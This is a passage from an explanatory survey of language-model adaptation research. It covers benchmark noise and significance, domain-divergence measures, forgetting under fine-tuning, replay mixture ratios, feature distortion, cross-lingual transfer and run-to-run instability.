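The tests were also too small to show whether the method had worked. Igbo had only two, one of which was a 100-question version of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Replacing words throughout the English text lowered the PIQA score from 72 to 71, a difference of one question. In longer training runs, scores moved between consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) by up to 16 points for Igbo, 10 for Yoruba and 6 for Amharic, while German scores typically moved by about one point.

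The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 70% right on 100 questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 4.6 × √2 = 6.5 points if their scores are independent. The difference has to exceed 1.96 × 6.5, or about 13 points, to pass the usual 95% test. The 16-point swing is about 2.5 standard errors, which is plausible as the largest of several dozen comparisons even if the model was not really changing.

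The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because their scores are not fully independent. Suppose exactly one model is right on 20 of the 100 questions and they agree on the rest. The better model must be right on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be statistically significant, which gives it a lead of 10 points. A credible gain on this test is therefore at least 10 to 13 points, and a cautious reader might want more than 16, since saving a different checkpoint could change the score by that much.

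Averaging over tests reduces the noise, but not enough here. Even if Igbo's other test had no noise, the average of the two would need to change by five to six points to stand out from the noise. None of the word replacement results for the four African languages clearly exceeds this kind of noise. The largest gain was 4.9 points for a smaller Yoruba model, mostly from eight extra correct answers on PIQA.

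By the same calculation, the fall in Kannada words from 75% to 5% of Gemini's answers is far too large to be noise. The last step, from 10% to 5%, is less certain. Devadiga and Chopra report p < 0.001 for every step, but if five answers out of 100 improved and none got worse, an exact test gives p = 0.06. The 12 tests in the Chichewa experiment are larger, so a difference of a little over one point in their average would probably be distinguishable from noise. The 2.2 points from translated pages exceed that, but the 0.7 from refining and the 0.2 from English pages do not.

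For a model that scores around 70%, a test would need about 4,000 questions for a two-point gain to reach the 95% threshold, or about 2,000 if the two models' answers differed on a fifth of them. Training each model several times would reduce the noise from training, but a test with only 100 questions would still be too small.

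## Which properties of a method predict gains and losses

A large enough test can show whether a method worked on one kind of text. To predict whether it will work on another, researchers have to vary one property across many domains or languages, such as the distance between source and target, the share of general text in the training mixture, or which weights they train.

### Measuring the distance between domains

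Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two collections. If P and Q are the word frequencies in the source and target, and M is the average of the two, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the word frequencies are identical and 1 if the collections share no words. Suppose the source consists of "said" and "court" in equal numbers, and the target of "said" and "patient" in equal numbers. M is then ½ for "said" and ¼ for each of the other words. In the first sum, "said" contributes ½ log₂(1) = 0 and "court" contributes ½ log₂(2) = ½. The second sum is also ½, so the divergence is ½.

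Proxy A-distance uses the error rate, e, of a domain classifier like the one in adversarial adaptation. The distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6.

In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) tested how well 12 measures predict the drop in a model's score when it moves to a new domain. In each of 130 scenarios, they trained DistilBERT on one dataset and tested it on another. The table shows how four of the measures correlate with the size of the drop.

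| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Cosine distance between representations | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Overlap correlates negatively because the drop is smaller when more vocabulary is shared. No measure was best on all three tasks, and the popular cosine distance was nearly useless for predicting the drop. Simple word counts did about as well as measures computed from a neural network's representations.

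Even the good measures leave much of the variation in the drops unexplained. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for half of it (0.71² = 0.50), and a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only 17%. One reason may be that a dataset is not a single domain. Kashyap and colleagues checked whether texts cluster by dataset and found that many were about as close to another dataset as to their own.

A large drop shows that there is room for improvement, but whether adaptation will provide it depends on other distances. Continued pretraining should help more if the target is far from the model's original training data, and less if the adaptation text is far from the task. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni's phrase overlap measures how close the adaptation text is to the task.

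### When more target text makes the fit worse

Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, examined how a domain's distance from the original training data affects adaptation. They continued pretraining five models, including three sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, on one narrow domain at a time. Half of the domains were Wikipedia topics, such as agriculture and philosophy, and half were drawn from research papers in physics and mathematics. After one pass over a domain's training text, they measured perplexity on held-out text from the same domain.

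Perplexity always improved on the research papers but tended to get worse on Wikipedia, even though the model had just trained on the same kind of text. For some Wikipedia domains, loss rose on the part of the training text the model saw first. The Wikipedia domains were closer to the models' original training data, as measured by the distance between average representations. This pattern is consistent with the slight rise in RoBERTa's loss on news.

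The contrast is probably weaker in general than in these results, because Öncel and colleagues reported the 20 domains on which perplexity changed most. Much of the increase in perplexity also had little to do with the domains. In the one model they examined token by token, loss increased most on line breaks, which are common in the test text. Suppose line breaks make up 5% of the tokens and their loss rises by 2, while the loss on all other tokens falls by 0.05. The average loss then rises by about 0.05, even though the model predicts the actual words better.

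The study included no tasks that could have shown the models becoming less useful on Wikipedia topics. It does support checking what a model has already been trained on before adapting it. Both gains and losses were smaller for the larger models.

### Why further training overwrites abilities

A network has no separate store for each ability. The same weights help it to summarise a contract, finish a story and do arithmetic, and training on contracts adjusts them with only contracts in view. If g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target text (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), each step moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, the loss on general text changes by:

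−η (g_general · g_target)

Training on the adaptation text improves the model on both that text and general text when the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive. If the gradients conflict, the product is negative and the general loss rises. Ordinary adaptation training does not correct this because the developer is not measuring the general loss.

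How much a model forgets depends on which weights training can change. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (October 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 393,000 legal and 393,000 biomedical examples. The "General" score is the average of ten tests, mostly of common sense, reading and basic science.

| Training | General | Biomedical | Legal |
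|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 66.2 | 60.3 |
| All weights | 51.6 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| Low-rank updates | 66.3 | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| Extra layers added, all weights trained | 52.8 | 51.0 | 55.7 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered scores on the general tests by 16 points. On one of them, predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 34.2%. Low-rank updates lowered scores by only 1.5 points.

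Plain fine-tuning also lowered the scores in the two domains that the model had trained on. The legal average combines one large gain with two large losses. Accuracy on CaseHOLD rose from 52.3% to 76.1%, but a developer who tested only on CaseHOLD would have missed the drops from 68.0% to 46.0% on general legal knowledge and from 60.6% to 39.5% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

The last row of the table comes from upcycling, which adds copies of the model's feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router that decides which experts process each piece of text. The extra capacity did nothing to prevent forgetting when all the weights were trainable. Cao and colleagues then froze the original layers and trained one expert per domain, after first using 256 examples from each domain to teach the router to tell them apart. This version scored 68.4 on biomedicine and 69.0 on law,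 above the base model in both. Freezing the old weights and sending text to the right expert evidently mattered more than the number of weights.

Plain fine-tuning did much less harm to Qwen3, which also has 8 billion parameters. Its biomedical average fell by only 1.6 points and its legal average rose by 2.7, so a 16-point loss is not typical of fine-tuning. The learning rate may have suited one model better than the other, and base models also differ in how easily fine-tuning damages them. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to later updates, enough that the extra pretraining can lower scores after instruction tuning.

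Low-rank updates restrict how far a model can move from its starting point, which also limits what it can learn. In Chichewa, full training did better than low-rank updates of every size. Low-rank updates suit a model that already knows the language and needs to specialise, but learning a new language may require more change than they allow.

### Replay and the critical mixture ratio

With replay, each training step reduces a mixture of the general and target losses. The general text takes up computing time that the developer could use for target text, so the developer needs to know how much general text is enough.

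Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, define the critical mixture ratio as the largest share of domain text that satisfies two conditions at the end of training:

- The loss on general text is no higher than before, apart from a small tolerance that the developer chooses.
- The loss on domain text is lower than before.

The best share of domain text in the training data is the largest one at which the model forgets no more than the developer will accept. With a smaller share, the model learns less about the domain than it could have.

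To measure the ratio, they pretrained models with 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then continued training for another 20 billion tokens on mixtures with different shares of financial text. The general loss typically rose at first, then fell if the mixture contained enough general text. Both the general loss and the domain loss followed curves of the form L(R) = αRˢ + β, where R is the share of domain text and α, s and β are constants fitted to the results. A developer can therefore try a few mixtures and calculate the critical ratio from the curves.

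For finance, the ratio was 29.8% in the model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% in the one with 940 million, or about 6 and 7 billion tokens of financial text in a run of 20 billion. For research papers, which were more common in the original training data, the smaller model's ratio was 36.7%. Larger models and closer domains thus need less replay, but even then about two thirds of the training went into maintaining performance on general text.

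These percentages would not apply directly to a current model. Gu and colleagues measured loss rather than task performance, and their models had trained on far less text than a modern one. They could also replay some of the original training data, whereas someone who downloads a model has to guess what that data was. The calculation also assumes that general ability must not decline, but a hospital that wants a model only for German discharge notes might accept some decline.

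Besides protecting old abilities, replay may improve the fine-tuning itself, as the title of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) indicates. The Hitachi results also suggest this, since the adapted model wrote worse answers about JP1 when the researchers left out the general Japanese text. A developer with no suitable text to replay can merge the adapted model with its base model instead.

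### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can make a model forget abilities it had before, and it can also limit how well the new ability carries over to other domains. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the output layer.

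Their argument works even in a tiny model. Suppose the network turns an input (x₁, x₂) into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the output layer multiplies this feature by v. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is ideal because v = 2 would then make every answer right. But x₂ is 0 in all the training examples.

Linear probing can change only v. It finds v = 2, which is also correct for inputs that the training data never covered.

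Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. If v starts at 0 and the steps are small, training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, while b₂ stays at 1 because no training example involved x₂. The model now fits its training data exactly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because the output layer has adjusted to a feature that changed in only one direction.

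Something similar could happen to a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on restaurant reviews. Training changes the features for words like "tender" and "overcooked", and the output layer adapts to those changes. The features for "gripping" change little, so the adapted output layer no longer fits them.

The remedy is to train the output layer alone first, then fine-tune all the layers. In the tiny model, training the output layer reaches v = 2, so fine-tuning has nothing left to correct. In a real network, fine-tuning still improves the features for the task but doesn't need to change them as much.

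Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of image datasets. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in distribution and 59% out of distribution, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. The two-stage method beat full fine-tuning by about one point in distribution and ten points out of distribution. Distortion was a problem only when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large. With weaker features or very similar datasets, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing out of distribution too.

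### Feature distortion in language models

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) applied the two-stage method to RoBERTa on 13 text classification datasets. The method again outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in and out of distribution, and changed the features less.

They also found a second reason why it works. The output layer's weights grow much larger during the first stage. On a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, their overall size rose from 0.8 to 31. With weights this large, a slight change in the features is enough to change the answer, so the second stage can correct errors without changing the features much.

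However, large output weights can make the model overconfident. On the same dataset, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points with the two-stage method and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without changing any answers. The two methods had nearly the same average gap as each other, both before and after this correction.

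Results from other studies of text are less uniform. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compared models that scored equally well in distribution. Models that answered from a prompt, with or without examples, held up better on new datasets than fine-tuned models. Fully fine-tuned models were the least robust, although they reached the highest scores on the original dataset. Training only a small number of weights made no noticeable difference to robustness.

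*SAFT* (2024) is more favourable to training fewer weights. Its method updates only a sparse selection of them, and it consistently beat full fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data across five kinds of task. It also beat low-rank updates on four of the five. Which weights a developer trains may matter as well as how many, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't settle this.

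In many ordinary cases there may be little to fix. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) examined 14 pairs of training and test datasets and found that fine-tuned models with over 90% accuracy on the standard test did not break down on the new one. Models that judge inference or answer reading questions still failed some deliberately difficult tests. None of this work on text involved a shift as large as the one from news to hospital notes, and the theory predicts the most damage from shifts that large. The two-stage method takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, so it is worth trying when a model must work on text unlike its labelled examples.

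### Which languages help one another

Distance between languages is harder to define than distance between domains, since two languages may share almost no words. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured its effect directly as part of a study with 774 training runs. They trained one model on a target language alone and another on an equal mixture of the target and a second language. The transfer score is:

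(2d − s) / d

Here d is the 42 billion tokens used to train the single-language model, and s is the number of tokens the mixed model needs to reach the same loss on the target language. If the second language neither helps nor hinders, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the mixed model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

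They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results. Sharing a script mattered most. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average, against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so a randomly chosen second language is more likely to slow learning than to speed it up, even if it uses the same script. Belonging to the same language family also helped.

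The best partners were often large languages. English was among the five most helpful for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Hebrew was among them for 11, which is unexpected given its script and language family.

How much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return (the correlation over all pairs was −0.11). Scores were similar in both directions mainly for pairs that shared both a language family and a script, such as French and Spanish.

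These results partly explain why training on 20 African languages helped Luganda, which has a close relative among them, but harmed Wolof. All three languages are normally written in Latin letters, so a shared script was not enough to help Wolof. But the results come from training new models on two languages at once, and continued pretraining may have different effects.

Longpre and colleagues also estimated what it costs to add languages. They fitted the loss on each language with:

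L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. The other letters are fitted constants. The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so more languages require a larger model, and that of ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text as languages are added. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

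### Adapting a model or training a new one

A developer who wants a model for one language can adapt a multilingual model or train a new one from scratch. In the same study, Longpre and colleagues tried both for eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The adapted model was ahead at first, but the new one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion training tokens, depending on the language. It is therefore better to adapt a model when training on fewer tokens than that range, and to train a new one when training on more.

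The crossover comes later for larger models. The study's formula for the necessary computation is roughly 1.11 million × N^1.65. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so the formula gives a crossover at about 206 billion tokens for 2 billion parameters and about 510 billion for 8 billion. (The paper prints two values for the constant, and only this one agrees with the measured range.)

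Adapting an existing model is almost always the better choice for underrepresented languages. Yu and colleagues found 258 million tokens of Yoruba, which a developer would have to repeat more than 550 times to reach 144 billion. The exact crossover also depends on the starting model. One that had trained longer, or on more of the target language, would probably keep its lead longer than the models in this study.

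### Gains that change from run to run

Even with a suitable target and mixture, the same general approach can give different results, as in two Portuguese projects. *Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results to date on several Portuguese benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters, after extensive trials to choose the training data and settings for both new and adapted models. The earlier *Juru* improved on its base model in Brazilian law but scored below it on general exams. The projects used different base models, texts and tests, so comparing them can't show which choice caused the different results.

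Developers can't control some of the variation in results. A random seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, August 2026) tested how far this could affect a published result. Earlier work had found that a new model learns English from up to 33% less text if it first trains on an artificial language made of matching brackets. That figure came from a single run. The study trained models on each of four artificial languages before each of six European ones, with two tokenizers and three seeds. The table counts the results for the smallest models. "Expected by chance" is what would happen if the preliminary training had no effect and each run were equally likely to show a gain or a loss.

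| Setups | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 20 | 22 | 6 |
| Expected by chance | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Llama tokenizer (24) | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma tokenizer (24) | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Consistent gains were more than three times as common as expected by chance, so the method probably has some effect. But in nearly half of the setups, a researcher who did only one run could have reported either a gain or a loss. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of eight setups, while Albanian had them in only one.

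The tokenizer made a large difference. With Gemma's, the counts are close to the 3, 18 and 3 expected by chance for 24 setups. The artificial languages represent brackets as numbers. Gemma's tokenizer splits these into single digits, which may hide the pattern the model is supposed to learn. The setups are also less independent than they appear in the table, because one unlucky run without preliminary training would make all four artificial languages look good in comparison.

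Riazhskykh and colleagues tested whether properties of the six languages, such as sentence length and richness of word forms, predict the gains, and found almost no stable relation among more than 20 candidates. They recommend repeating at least some of the experiments in any such study. If a method has no effect, the chance of seeing a gain is one half in a single run, one eighth in all of three runs, and about 3% in all of five. Five runs are practical for a model with 154 million parameters, but adapting a model with 14 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens takes so much compute that researchers usually do it once.
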